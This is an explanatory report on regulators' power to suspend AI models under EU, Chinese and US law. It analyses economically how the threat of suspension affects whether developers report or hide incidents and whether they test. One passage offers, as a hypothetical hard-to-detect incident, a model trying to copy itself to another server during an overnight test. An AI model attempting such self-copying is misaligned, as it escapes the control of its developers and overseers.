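# Suspending AI models as a regulatory sanction: effects on safety and on the reporting of incidents

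## What does it mean to suspend an AI model, and who can order it?

An AI model is suspended when an order, or a developer's step to comply with one, makes the model or a product built on it temporarily unavailable to some or all users. Regulators have used this sanction against chatbots since 2023, when Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, gained enforcement powers over the most capable AI models, including the power to request that a developer take a model off the market. Supporters of such powers expect developers to be more careful when they could lose a whole product. But that threat could also give developers a good reason to hide faults or avoid looking for them. Which effect prevails depends partly on what the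 law says about who can order a suspension, on what evidence, for how long, and with what penalty for ignoring it.

### Suspension and its neighbours

Lawyers and journalists use terms like "suspend" loosely, so an invented example may help. Suppose a company trains a model and uses it to run a chatbot called Wren. People use Wren through a website and a phone app, and other businesses pay to build the model into their own products. Wren also has a feature that makes pictures, and a newspaper finds that the feature will turn a photograph of a real person into a nude.

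A regulator could restrict Wren by telling the company to switch off the picture feature or keep it from children, leaving the rest of the product unchanged. A suspension would take the whole chatbot offline until the picture feature has safeguards that work. Withdrawal would stop the company from taking on new subscribers or business customers, but existing ones would keep the product. A recall would also require the company to disable the product for existing customers. A permanent ban has no end date and no condition that would lift it. An injunction is a court order that could impose any of these measures, and a company that disobeyed it would be in contempt of court.

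The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions article of the EU's AI Act, defines two of the terms, recall and withdrawal. Recall means any measure "aiming to achieve" an AI system's return to its provider (the Act's word for the developer), its removal from service or the disabling of its use. Withdrawal means any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. The distinction comes from product safety, where it matters whether a faulty kettle is still in the warehouse or already in somebody's kitchen. It nearly disappears for a chatbot. Wren's users hold no copy, and each answer comes from the company's servers, so a company that stops supplying answers has in effect recalled the product as well. Both definitions cover AI systems, meaning products such as Wren, but not AI models, meaning the trained engine underneath, although the Act uses the same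 two words when it gives power over models. Courts will presumably apply the same meanings to models.

The target of an order matters as much as its type. An order against Wren's model also cuts off every business that built on it, while an order against the picture feature does not affect most users. Removing the app from an app store leaves the website available. An order limited to one country requires the company to work out where its users are, and some will disguise their location. In the AI Act, "making available on the market" means commercial supply to others, so a company that withdrew its model from sale could apparently keep using it internally.

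Some models cannot be fully recalled. A model consists of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces, and some developers publish these so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer usually does not know who holds copies and cannot delete them, and anyone with a copy can alter it or upload it elsewhere. A regulator can still order the developer to remove the official download, and can pursue hosting sites and companies that build the model into products. These measures can fit the EU definition of recall, which requires only that a measure aim to disable the system, but private copies will keep working. For developers of open-weight models, the threat of suspension is therefore much stronger before release than afterwards.

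### Corrective and punitive suspension

Corrective and punitive suspensions differ in what ends them. A corrective suspension of Wren ends when the picture feature is safe, regardless of who was to blame for the fault. A punitive suspension responds to past conduct and runs its full term even if the company repaired the feature on the first day. American regulators have imposed something close to a punitive suspension on a company that used AI. In a December 2023 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. The ban lasts five years even if a better system becomes available, although the agency's stated purpose was to protect shoppers.

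The distinction between corrective and punitive suspensions is less clear in practice. A company that is suspended for two months loses the same revenue under either label, and a regulator can prolong a corrective suspension by being slow or strict in deciding what counts as a repair. The label matters more for what the developer can do about the suspension. Under a corrective order, the developer has some control over how long the suspension lasts, and so has a reason to repair the fault quickly. Under a punitive order, it has no such reason once the suspension has begun, so any benefit has to come from deterrence beforehand.

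### Why a suspension is not simply a large fine

The statutes set a maximum for most fines. They set none for the cost of a suspension. Take a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion a year, a fifth of which comes from the EU. The highest fine for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, here €300 million. If the company has to close its service in the EU, and all its EU revenue depends on that service, it loses about €5.5 million a day. The loss overtakes the highest possible fine on the 55th day. In general, if *f* is the ceiling of the fine as a share of annual worldwide turnover, and *s* is the share of turnover that the suspended service brings in, the two costs are equal after

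365 × *f* / *s* days.

For a company with one product, suspended everywhere, that is eleven days.

These figures are rough. They measure revenue rather than profit, and a company saves a good deal in computing costs while its chatbot is switched off. But customers who move to a competitor during a suspension may not come back, so the loss can continue after the order ends. A fine also differs in timing, because it normally comes at the end of a procedure. If a court later annuls the fine, the company gets its money back, but a court cannot undo a two-month suspension during which competitors kept operating.

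A suspension also harms people who did nothing wrong. Wren's users lose a tool that some of them use every day, and a small firm that built its product on Wren's model may lose that product. Regulators know this and may be reluctant to suspend a model as a result, which would make the threat less believable than its severity suggests.

### The EU's AI Act: models

The EU's 2024 AI Act has separate procedures for models and for the systems built on them, and Wren's maker would face both. Only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks.

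*Article 93* allows the European Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The text sets no such condition for withdrawal or recall, so as written, the most severe measures are subject to fewer conditions than risk reduction. The general EU principle of proportionality should limit their use. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

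Under the Act, the Commission "requests" rather than "orders" that a developer withdraw a model. A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to breaches of the Act's rules for models and to misleading answers to the Commission's questions. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that refusing an information request is finable on its own, and that the powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate for them. A developer could therefore refuse to withdraw a model and pay the fine instead. If it earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, a fine of 3 percent would equal about 55 days of its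 EU revenue, though the Commission could presumably fine a continuing refusal again.

The European Commission gained a stronger tool in July 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedural rules for these cases. Under Article 5(3), the Commission may order interim measures even before it opens proceedings, including measures that keep a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the Commission must make a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning one based on first appearances. The provision uses the word "order" and sets no time limit for the measures. A developer subject to such an order would very likely challenge it. The AI Act authorised the Commission to write "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines, and one can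 argue that a power to block a model is more than an arrangement. Article 101 of the Act also does not list disobeying an interim measure among the things the Commission can fine, so the Commission would have to rely on the underlying infringement.

Article 94 gives developers the same procedural rights that EU law gives sellers of ordinary products. They must receive a statement of the exact grounds for a measure and at least 10 working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, the hearing follows the measure. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* sets out the provision's purpose and the accompanying recital. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the clock, up to a total of ten years, excluding time spent in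 court. The Court of Justice of the EU can review every decision, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms, and may cancel, reduce or raise a fine. Bringing a case does not automatically put a decision on hold, so the developer has to ask the Court for that separately.

The Commission may not be able to make full use of these powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The July rules allow the Commission to demand access to a model's weights and source code, and to make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. But the Commission has described "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool, with fines and market restrictions in reserve if dialogue fails. For models on the market before August 2025, full enforcement begins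 only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### The EU's AI Act: chatbots and other systems

The Act originally left national authorities to police AI systems, but they were slow to get ready. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note for the European Parliament's research service, counted contact points for only eight of the 27 member states as of March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming them. In July 2026 a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved oversight of the most prominent systems to the AI Office in Brussels. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Office now has exclusive competence over systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and over systems integrated into the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in critical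 infrastructure and in products with their own safety laws. Wren would fall to the AI Office, as ChatGPT does.

The AI Office can issue orders about these systems as well as requests. The amending regulation, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, gives it the powers of a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that pulls unsafe toys and chargers from shops. Under the 2019 regulation that sets out those powers, also on EUR-Lex, the authority must first find that a product is liable to compromise users' health or safety or that it breaks the applicable law. It then requires the company to correct the problem within a set period, by anything from adding a warning label to recalling the product immediately or making it inoperable. If the company does not act, or the risk persists, the authority must ensure that the product leaves the market or that its supply is restricted. Where a serious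 risk remains and nothing else works, it can require internet companies to block access to a website. The developer again has 10 working days to be heard, except in an emergency. The AI Office must also notify a country's authority before taking a system off that country's market.

This is almost purely corrective suspension, since each step depends on a fault that still exists. A recent addition to the Act's list of prohibited practices works in a similar way. It bans systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and under the July amendments it applies from 2 December 2026. Orrick notes that the ban covers both tools built for the purpose and systems where such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible because reasonable safeguards are missing. Under that test, Wren's picture feature would be illegal until its safeguards were adequate.

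Fines for systems reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million for most breaches, and 7 percent or €35 million for prohibited practices. To enforce compliance, the AI Office can add a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. The company in the earlier example takes in about €27 million a day worldwide, so its daily penalty could not exceed about €1.4 million, while staying open in the EU would bring it €5.5 million a day. Any company that earns more than 5 percent of its turnover in the EU takes in more each day by disobeying than the daily penalty costs it. It would also face the fines, and its website might be blocked. Few large companies would want an open fight with the EU, but the financial penalties alone do not compel them to obey.

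### Other EU powers: platforms and personal data

On 31 August 2026 the Commission also added ChatGPT to the list of services with extra duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It was the first AI chatbot on the list, according to CNA's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The threshold for the list is 45 million monthly users in the EU. The extra duties begin four months after designation and include assessing and reducing the risks that the service creates for society. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover, and daily penalties can reach 5 percent of average daily turnover.

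Taking a whole service offline under the Digital Services Act is hard. The Commission must first have exhausted its other powers, and the infringement must persist and cause serious harm. The Commission can then ask the national regulator in the company's home state to go to court. A judge may restrict access for four weeks at a time, but only if the infringement involves a crime that threatens people's life or safety. Suspending a single feature is much easier. In April 2024 the Commission told TikTok that it intended to use its power to act in urgent cases to suspend a scheme that paid users for watching videos. TikTok itself halted the scheme within days and later made a binding commitment not to bring it back in the EU.

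Regulators first used a power in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Under Article 58(2)(f), a national data-protection authority may impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing" of personal data. The order applies to data rather than the product, but it has much the same effect as suspending a chatbot, which cannot answer people without processing what they type. The authority can impose it for a breach of data-protection law, such as training on personal data without a legal basis or failing to keep children out, whether or not the chatbot is dangerous in other ways.

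The authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment takes the lead. If a company has no establishment in the EU, each national authority may act alone, as Italy's did in 2023. In an emergency, another authority can bypass the lead authority with a measure that lasts no more than three months and applies only on its own territory. The company can appeal to the national courts. A company that ignores a ban can be fined up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. The GDPR also allows a "definitive" ban, which is close to a permanent prohibition, at least on the processing in question.

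### China

China's law has the most direct wording of those considered here. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. Under Article 21, where no other law already sets a penalty for the violation, the authorities may warn a company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem within a set time. If the company refuses, or if the circumstances are serious, they may order it to suspend the service. The second ground distinguishes this power from the European ones, because it could allow the authorities to suspend a service as punishment even after the company has fixed the problem. Article 20 provides for technical measures, in practice blocking, against foreign services that break the rules.

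The Measures set no fine of their own. An earlier draft included one of up to 100,000 yuan, but the final version refers to other statutes instead. One of these, the Personal Information Protection Law, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover for serious violations. It also lets the authorities order an app that handles personal data unlawfully to suspend or end its service. A company may ask a higher authority to reconsider the decision, or sue in court.

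### The United States, and laws that only fine

No US federal agency has a general power to suspend an AI model because it is unsafe, though bills before Congress would change that. The export-control order of June 2026 that led to the suspension of two Anthropic models rested on trade law. The states mostly rely on consumer protection law. An attorney general who believes a chatbot deceives or harms the public can sue and ask a judge for an injunction, as Florida did against OpenAI in September 2026. Scribner (2026), in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, called a statewide shutdown "an extreme scenario", but pointed out that an injunction could make a company choose between changing its product in the state and withdrawing parts of it there.

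States can also prohibit particular uses by statute. Illinois bars AI from providing mental-health treatment on its own, and Nevada prohibits AI systems from posing as mental-health providers. These bans are permanent but narrow. Companies can challenge any such measure in court, and federal law may override some of them, as Scribner notes. Fines for deceptive practices are usually small per violation, up to $10,000 in Florida for a wilful one, but a widely used chatbot can produce many violations.

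California's SB 53, the best-known American law on advanced AI, gives no one the power to suspend a model. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The Act's only sanction is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the attorney general can seek in court. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in under an hour. To stop a model, the attorney general would have to sue under another statute, such as the state's unfair-competition law. The omission looks deliberate. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to build in the means for a full shutdown and allowed the attorney general to seek injunctions, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also relies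 mainly on financial penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Law | Trigger for suspension | Procedure | Appeal | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | "Necessary and appropriate"; for an urgent order, risk of serious damage and a *prima facie* infringement | Commission request, often after dialogue; 10 working days to respond unless urgent | Court of Justice of the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
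| EU AI Act, systems under the AI Office | Risk to health or safety, or breach of the law | Demand for correction, then withdrawal, recall or prohibition; 10 working days to respond unless urgent | Court of Justice of the EU | 3% or €15 million; 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices; daily penalties |
| Digital Services Act | Persistent infringement, serious harm, and a crime that threatens life or safety | National regulator applies to a court; four weeks, renewable | National courts; Court of Justice for Commission decisions | 6% of worldwide turnover; daily penalties |
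| GDPR | Breach of data-protection law | Order from a national authority; emergency orders last up to three months | National courts | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million |
| China's Interim Measures | Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | Order from the competent authority | Administrative reconsideration or a lawsuit | None of their own; other statutes apply |
| US state consumer law | Deceptive or unfair practice | Attorney general sues; a judge decides | Higher courts | Varies; in Florida $10,000 per wilful violation |
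| California's SB 53 | No power to suspend | Attorney general sues for a penalty | Higher courts | $1 million per violation |

Some of these laws favour self-reporting in setting fines. Under Article 83 of the GDPR, an authority setting a fine must consider whether the company itself reported the infringement. Article 99 of the AI Act has a similar factor for AI systems, but Article 101, which covers models, does not mention it. None of the provisions in the table includes such a factor for suspension. The European powers depend on the risk or the breach, and China's depend on a refusal to comply or the seriousness of the case, so a fault can justify an order whether the developer reported it or a journalist found it. EU authorities must act proportionately, so a lenient one could still take the report into account, but a developer deciding whether to report a fault has no guarantee of this.

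## When does a harsher penalty produce more safety, and when more silence?

A developer that finds a fault in its model has to decide whether to tell the authority. European and Chinese authorities could suspend the model whether or not the developer reports the fault, so a report may lead to the suspension the developer fears. Silence is also risky, because the authority may hear of the fault from someone else. Economists have studied this kind of choice for decades, mostly among polluters and makers of dangerous products. Their work suggests that a harsher penalty makes a firm more careful as long as the firm would still report its faults. Beyond a certain point, the firm does better to hide them, and raising the penalty further makes it only a little more careful. That point depends most on how likely the authority is to find out on its own.

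### Expected penalties

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats law-breaking as an ordinary economic choice, in which people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. The deterrent is the penalty weighted by the chance of suffering it. A firm that faces a 10 percent chance of losing $360 million has an expected penalty of $36 million. If the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about averages, it will spend up to that amount to avoid the offence.

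The theory has the awkward implication that a government can save money by catching very few offenders and punishing them severely. Catching offenders requires police, inspectors and courts, while raising a penalty on paper costs almost nothing. In the theory, deterrence depends only on the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the penalty, so a higher penalty can make up for less enforcement. For AI, that would mean a small enforcement office that rarely investigates but threatens ruinous suspensions.

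Becker gave several reasons why a government might not want to go so far. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. Some offenders cannot pay for the harm they do. Most punishments other than fines also hurt people besides the offender. Becker measured this with a coefficient *b*, the cost of a punishment to society divided by its cost to the offender. It is about zero for a fine, because somebody else receives the money, and above one for prison, because the prisoner loses years of freedom and the public pays for the guards. A suspension is probably closer to prison because it also hurts the developer's users, although rivals gain some of the revenue the developer loses.

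Becker therefore preferred fines wherever offenders could pay them. He argued that if fines were set at the right level, antitrust authorities would not need to issue cease-and-desist orders or break up companies, because any firm whose conduct caused more harm than profit would stop voluntarily. This is a good argument against punitive suspension, which harms users for the sake of deterrence that a fine might achieve without harming them. It is much weaker against corrective suspension, because even a well-calculated fine does not protect anyone from a fault that has not been fixed.

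### The decision to report

Becker's offenders wait to see whether anyone catches them. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, gave them a further choice: they could confess and pay a certain sanction, or keep quiet and risk a larger one. Applied to suspension, their result is that a firm reports an incident if

*r* ≤ *p*(*S* + *C*).

Here *r* is the total cost of the incident to the firm after it reports, *p* is the probability that the authority discovers an unreported incident, *S* is the cost of the suspension that follows that discovery, and *C* is the penalty for concealment. The left side is the firm's cost if it reports the incident, and the right side is its expected cost if it doesn't.

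Suppose Wren's maker now has a worldwide turnover of $40 billion and loses $20 million for each day Wren is offline, so an 18-day suspension costs it *S* = $360 million. Suppose also that the authority suspends Wren for the full 18 days even if the company reports the fault itself, so *r* = *S*. If the chance of detection is 30 percent, silence costs the company an average of $108 million in suspensions. To make silence cost as much as reporting, the concealment penalty must add an average of $252 million. The company pays that penalty only 30 percent of the time, so it must be at least $840 million. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, the penalty must be at least $3.24 billion. The AI Act's 3 percent ceiling on fines would be $1.2 billion for this company. Even if the authority could use that whole amount to punish concealment, the company would report only if it put the chance of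 detection at about 23 percent or more.

The alternative is to make reporting cheaper. Suppose a company that reports in time has to repair the fault under supervision but keeps most of its service running, at a total cost of $60 million. If the probability of detection is 10 percent, a concealment penalty of $240 million is now enough, because 0.1 × ($360 million + $240 million) = $60 million.

| Detection probability | Concealment penalty needed if reporters also serve 18 days | Concealment penalty needed if reporting costs $60 million |
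|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6.84 billion | $840 million |
| 10% | $3.24 billion | $240 million |
| 20% | $1.44 billion | None |
| 30% | $840 million | None |

Kaplow and Shavell showed that leniency of this kind need not weaken the incentive to be careful. A company in the 10 percent case loses $60 million if it reports a fault and an average of $60 million if it does not, so preventing the fault is worth $60 million to it either way. Removing the discount would not strengthen that incentive, because the company would keep quiet and face the same average loss. The discount also saves the authority the cost of investigating companies that confess. The right discount is 1 − *p* of the full sanction, or 90 percent here, which is far more than most officials would naturally offer. Kaplow and Shavell thought that actual discounts were often too small, given how many violations go unpunished.

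If an authority makes suspensions longer for everybody, whether they reported or not, the same arithmetic gives the length at which a company stops reporting. With the concealment penalty still at the $1.2 billion ceiling and the detection probability at 10 percent, Wren's maker will report as long as the suspension costs it no more than *pC*/(1 − *p*), or $133 million, which is a little under seven days offline. Up to that length, each additional day adds the full $20 million to the cost of having a fault. Beyond it, the company conceals the fault, and each additional day adds only a tenth as much to the expected cost. Lengthening the suspension from just under seven days to 18 therefore raises the expected penalty only from about $133 million to $156 million, and the authority loses the report. At a detection probability of 30 percent, the limit is nearly 26 days, so the company would report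 under the same 18-day suspension and bear its full cost.

### What decides the chance of detection

Using a single detection probability, *p*, is a simplification. Some incidents are much easier to hide than others, and the company knows a good deal about each one. If thousands of users have seen Wren produce a nude picture of a politician, *p* is close to one and the company may as well report it. If two engineers noticed during an overnight test that the model had tried to copy itself to another server, *p* may be 2 percent. Under the more lenient terms above, hiding that incident would cost the company $12 million on average, while reporting it would cost $60 million. One of Kaplow and Shavell's explanations for why people stay silent even when offered a discount is that some know from their own circumstances that they are unlikely to be caught. A uniform discount will therefore bring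 in mostly reports of incidents that the authority had a fair chance of discovering anyway. The incidents that the authority most needs developers to report, because it is unlikely to discover them itself, require the biggest discount.

The authority's competence also matters. If it examines the right company but overlooks the fault one time in five, a 10 percent chance of detection falls to 8 percent, and the largest penalty a company will accept for reporting falls in proportion. Risk aversion raises that limit. A company that fears a large, uncertain loss will accept a certain loss somewhat above the expected loss from staying silent, so it will report on terms that a risk-neutral company would refuse.

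Rivals can also detect failures, and a suspension power may give them more reason to look. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) models firms that test each other's products in the hope of getting them blocked from sale. It finds that relying on competitors works well in industries with a moderate number of firms that have strong brands and high quality, and that testing by the regulator can crowd out competitors' testing and even reduce compliance. The market for the most capable AI models roughly fits that description. A competitor gains far more from taking Wren off the market than from seeing its maker pay a fine, so a harsher suspension could raise *p* along with *S*. But competitors can test only what they have access to, so they will find a jailbreak in a public chatbot sooner than a failure inside a company's training runs.

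A firm might also admit to a small violation to cover up a large one, as in the more general version of Kaplow and Shavell's model, where harmful acts differ in gravity. The best policy in that model is to investigate most often the firms that report nothing, less often those that report minor violations, and never those that admit to the worst violation, since they have nothing worse to hide. If an authority automatically closed the file on every incident reported as minor, developers would have an incentive to describe serious incidents as minor. Processing reports also costs money, so it can be right not to ask for reports of trivial violations.

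### Why early reports matter

Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, gave a reason why it matters whether the authority learns of a fault from the firm or by chance, even if deterrence is the same either way. In environmental cases, harm often continues after the violation, and a company that has concealed a leak cleans it up only if it is caught. A company that has reported the leak has nothing left to hide and can start at once. If a concealer has a 10 percent chance of being caught, nine in ten concealed leaks will continue.

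The parallel with AI is closer in some cases than in others. Wren's maker can repair a faulty filter overnight without telling anyone, which the owner of a leaking tank usually cannot do, so a concealed fault may still get fixed. But some remedies require disclosing the problem, such as warning people whose photographs the picture feature has already misused, telling businesses that built on the model to check their own products, or alerting other developers to a jailbreak that also works on their models. In those cases Innes's argument applies fully, and a penalty that leads firms to hide problems prolongs the harm it was meant to prevent.

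### Choosing not to know

The $60 million discount persuaded Wren's maker to report a fault it already knew about, but it may not be enough to make the company look for others.

A company that never tests cannot be guilty of concealment, so it faces only the suspension. At a detection probability of 10 percent, each undiscovered fault costs it an average of 0.1 × $360 million = $36 million. If it tests, finds the fault and reports it, it pays $60 million plus the cost of the test. On these numbers, the company saves an average of at least $24 million per fault by not testing. Raising the concealment penalty does not change this, because the penalty applies only to companies that know about a fault.

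The incentive for care in this example is therefore $36 million rather than $60 million, because a company can choose ignorance. If the authority lowered the cost of reporting to $30 million, it would give up only $6 million of deterrence, and testing would become worthwhile for any company that could do it for less than $6 million per fault found. The authority could instead raise the detection probability above 17 percent, so that a fault the company has not looked for costs it more than $60 million on average. It could also penalise the failure to test as heavily as concealment, which would raise the cost of ignorance to $60 million.

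The example leaves out the ordinary commercial reasons to test. A company that finds a fault before release can fix it with no incident to report, and one that finds it soon afterwards may avoid lawsuits and angry customers. If those savings exceed the $24 million plus the cost of the test, the company will test despite the penalties. So strategic ignorance is a bigger danger for faults that hurt outsiders, such as the people in the altered photographs, than for faults that annoy paying users.

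*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984), a theoretical paper on product quality, explains how a duty to disclose test results can discourage testing, even in the extreme case where testing is free. If sellers have no duty to publish their results, buyers suspect that a silent seller has had a bad one, so the seller has to test and publish to remove that suspicion. If sellers do have a duty to publish, buyers assume that a law-abiding seller would have disclosed any result, so they conclude that a silent seller hasn't tested. Silence then no longer suggests a bad result, and some sellers choose not to test.

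*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products are likely to do, at a cost that varies from firm to firm. Where disclosure is voluntary, firms announce good results and suppress bad ones. Customers become wary of silent firms, but not wary enough to make firms disclose bad results, because some silent firms really have not tested. Where disclosure is mandatory, a firm has to publish bad results too, so it earns less after a bad result than it would by hiding it. It also loses less by not testing, because customers no longer hold its silence against it. Both effects make testing less valuable to the firm, so fewer firms test.

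Polinsky and Shavell left open whether mandatory disclosure is better for consumers than voluntary disclosure. Under a mandatory rule, consumers hear whatever firms know, but firms have less reason to learn about risks. Either effect can be larger, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition for telling which. This conclusion holds if firms are liable only when they are negligent. If firms must compensate every victim regardless of fault, customers stop caring about the risk, the two disclosure rules become equivalent, and firms have a reason to learn about dangers because the dangers affect their own costs.

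In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers buy less of a risky product, whereas an authority with the power to suspend can stop all sales, which probably makes the problem worse. A firm in their model that must disclose its test results still gains something from a test because it can adjust its price to the result, so firms with cheap tests will run them. In the Wren example, the company is worse off knowing the result, so it would decline even a free test.

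A company that wants to remain ignorant of its product's faults can do so while complying with rules that make testing compulsory. Polinsky and Shavell accepted that mandatory disclosure would be right if a government could control testing perfectly, but their examples show that governments are far from doing so. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a rider of 150 pounds, but not with a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test for longer or check whether the smoke is poisonous. Testing an AI model is far more open-ended than testing a mattress, and the developer knows much better than the regulator where the faults are likely to be.

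Sellers may also tailor the test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) analyses sellers who can choose which test to run and whether to reveal the result. Simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate in such a market, and a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. A developer who can choose the test might prefer one that certifies Wren as "safe for general use" to one that records how often its safeguards fail.

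Firms that know about a problem can also claim ignorance. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes how sellers with sufficiently bad news can pass for sellers with no news. To impose a concealment penalty, an authority has to prove that the firm knew. If it can prove this in only half of the cases it uncovers, the penalty has to be twice as large, $480 million instead of $240 million. Authorities have some advantages over customers, since they can demand documents and, in some countries, testimony under oath.

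### Firms that police themselves

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, found a similar problem in how companies police their employees. A company that is liable for everything its staff do wrong has a reason to watch them more closely. But the logs, audits and internal memos that prevent some misconduct also make it easier for the government to prove the rest. If watching staff exposes the company to more liability than it prevents, a higher penalty leads the company to watch them less.

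Suppose the staff at Wren's maker make ten serious mistakes a year, each with a 10 percent chance of being detected and costing the company $360 million. The expected cost is $360 million a year. Closer monitoring prevents two of the mistakes, but its records raise the chance of detection for the other eight to 15 percent. The expected cost rises to $432 million, so the company is worse off even though it is safer. A larger penalty would increase this added cost in proportion. Before counting its own cost, monitoring would save the company money only if the chance of detection stayed below 12.5 percent.

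Lawmakers have tried to correct this by rewarding companies that monitor themselves. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares the traditional rule, under which a company is liable for its employees' wrongdoing however hard it tried to prevent it, with newer American schemes that reduce liability for companies that run compliance programmes or report violations. Some states went further and made environmental audit reports privileged, so nobody can use them as evidence against the company. Privilege stops companies from being penalised for discovering their own violations, but it also hides those discoveries from the authority. Reducing the sanction for companies that report gives them a reason both to monitor themselves and to tell the authority what they find.

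### What fines cannot do

If *p* is low, the penalty has to be high to deter, but a company can't pay a fine larger than what it owns. Coffee (1981) called this the deterrence trap in *No Soul To Damn*. If a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million by breaking the law and its chance of being caught is below 10 percent, a fine can't deter it, because even a fine that took everything it owned would cost less than $1 million on average.

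For most AI developers, the first limit on a fine is the legal maximum. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, a $1.2 billion fine amounts to an expected penalty of $120 million. At $20 million a day, Wren's maker earns $140 million by releasing a new version one week early, so on these figures the fine would not deter it from skipping a week of safety tests. Adding an 18-day suspension would raise the expected penalty to $156 million, just enough to deter it. Doubling the chance of detection would be a stronger deterrent, raising the expected penalty to $240 million without any suspension.

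The law sets no ceiling on the loss a suspension can cause, but a suspension cannot take more from a company than the company has. This seriously limits its effect on small developers. For example, a start-up might have one product, a total value of $50 million and no way to survive a suspension of any length. If the authority suspends any company that reports a fault, reporting costs the start-up $50 million. Hiding the fault costs it an average of $5 million if the probability of detection is 10 percent. A harsher penalty for concealment cannot raise that average, because detection already costs the company everything it has, so the company will always prefer to stay silent. The authority can change this only by lowering the cost of reporting, raising the chance of detection or threatening the company's managers personally.

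Coffee proposed a different sanction, the equity fine, in which the company would issue new shares to a public fund. This could take much of the company's value without draining the cash it needs for wages and repairs, and shareholders would bear the cost rather than employees and customers. It would suit a start-up whose value lies in its prospects, and users would keep their service. Because it would not stop a dangerous model, it could replace punitive suspensions but not corrective ones.

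### Penalties too severe to use

The calculations so far assume that an authority that discovers a hidden fault will impose the suspension. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, questioned that assumption for criminal courts. Jurors who must be sure beyond reasonable doubt become less likely to convict as the punishment grows, because a wrongful conviction would do more harm. A policy of maximum penalties for every offence may therefore encourage crime. Andreoni concluded that penalties should rise with the gravity of the offence.

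Regulators hesitate to disconnect millions of people, even though they do not apply the reasonable-doubt test. Suppose that an authority that has discovered a hidden fault would impose an 18-day suspension in one case out of five, and a five-day suspension in nine out of ten. If each day of suspension costs the company $20 million, the the longer suspension costs it an average of $72 million after discovery and the shorter one $90 million, so the milder threat deters more. These figures are invented, and no one has measured how regulators' willingness to suspend a chatbot varies with the length of the suspension. It seems plausible that they are less willing to impose longer suspensions, at least for products on which hospitals, schools or other businesses rely.

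If companies doubt that the authority will ever suspend a model, they have little to fear from reporting incidents, so the authority may receive plenty of reports from firms that take few precautions. The worst case is an authority that readily acts on a company's own report but hesitates to act on evidence it found itself, which the company will contest. Reporting an incident is then riskier for the company than having it discovered. An authority can create this situation unintentionally, because a company's own report is usually the best evidence it will get.

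### Suspension near the top of a ladder

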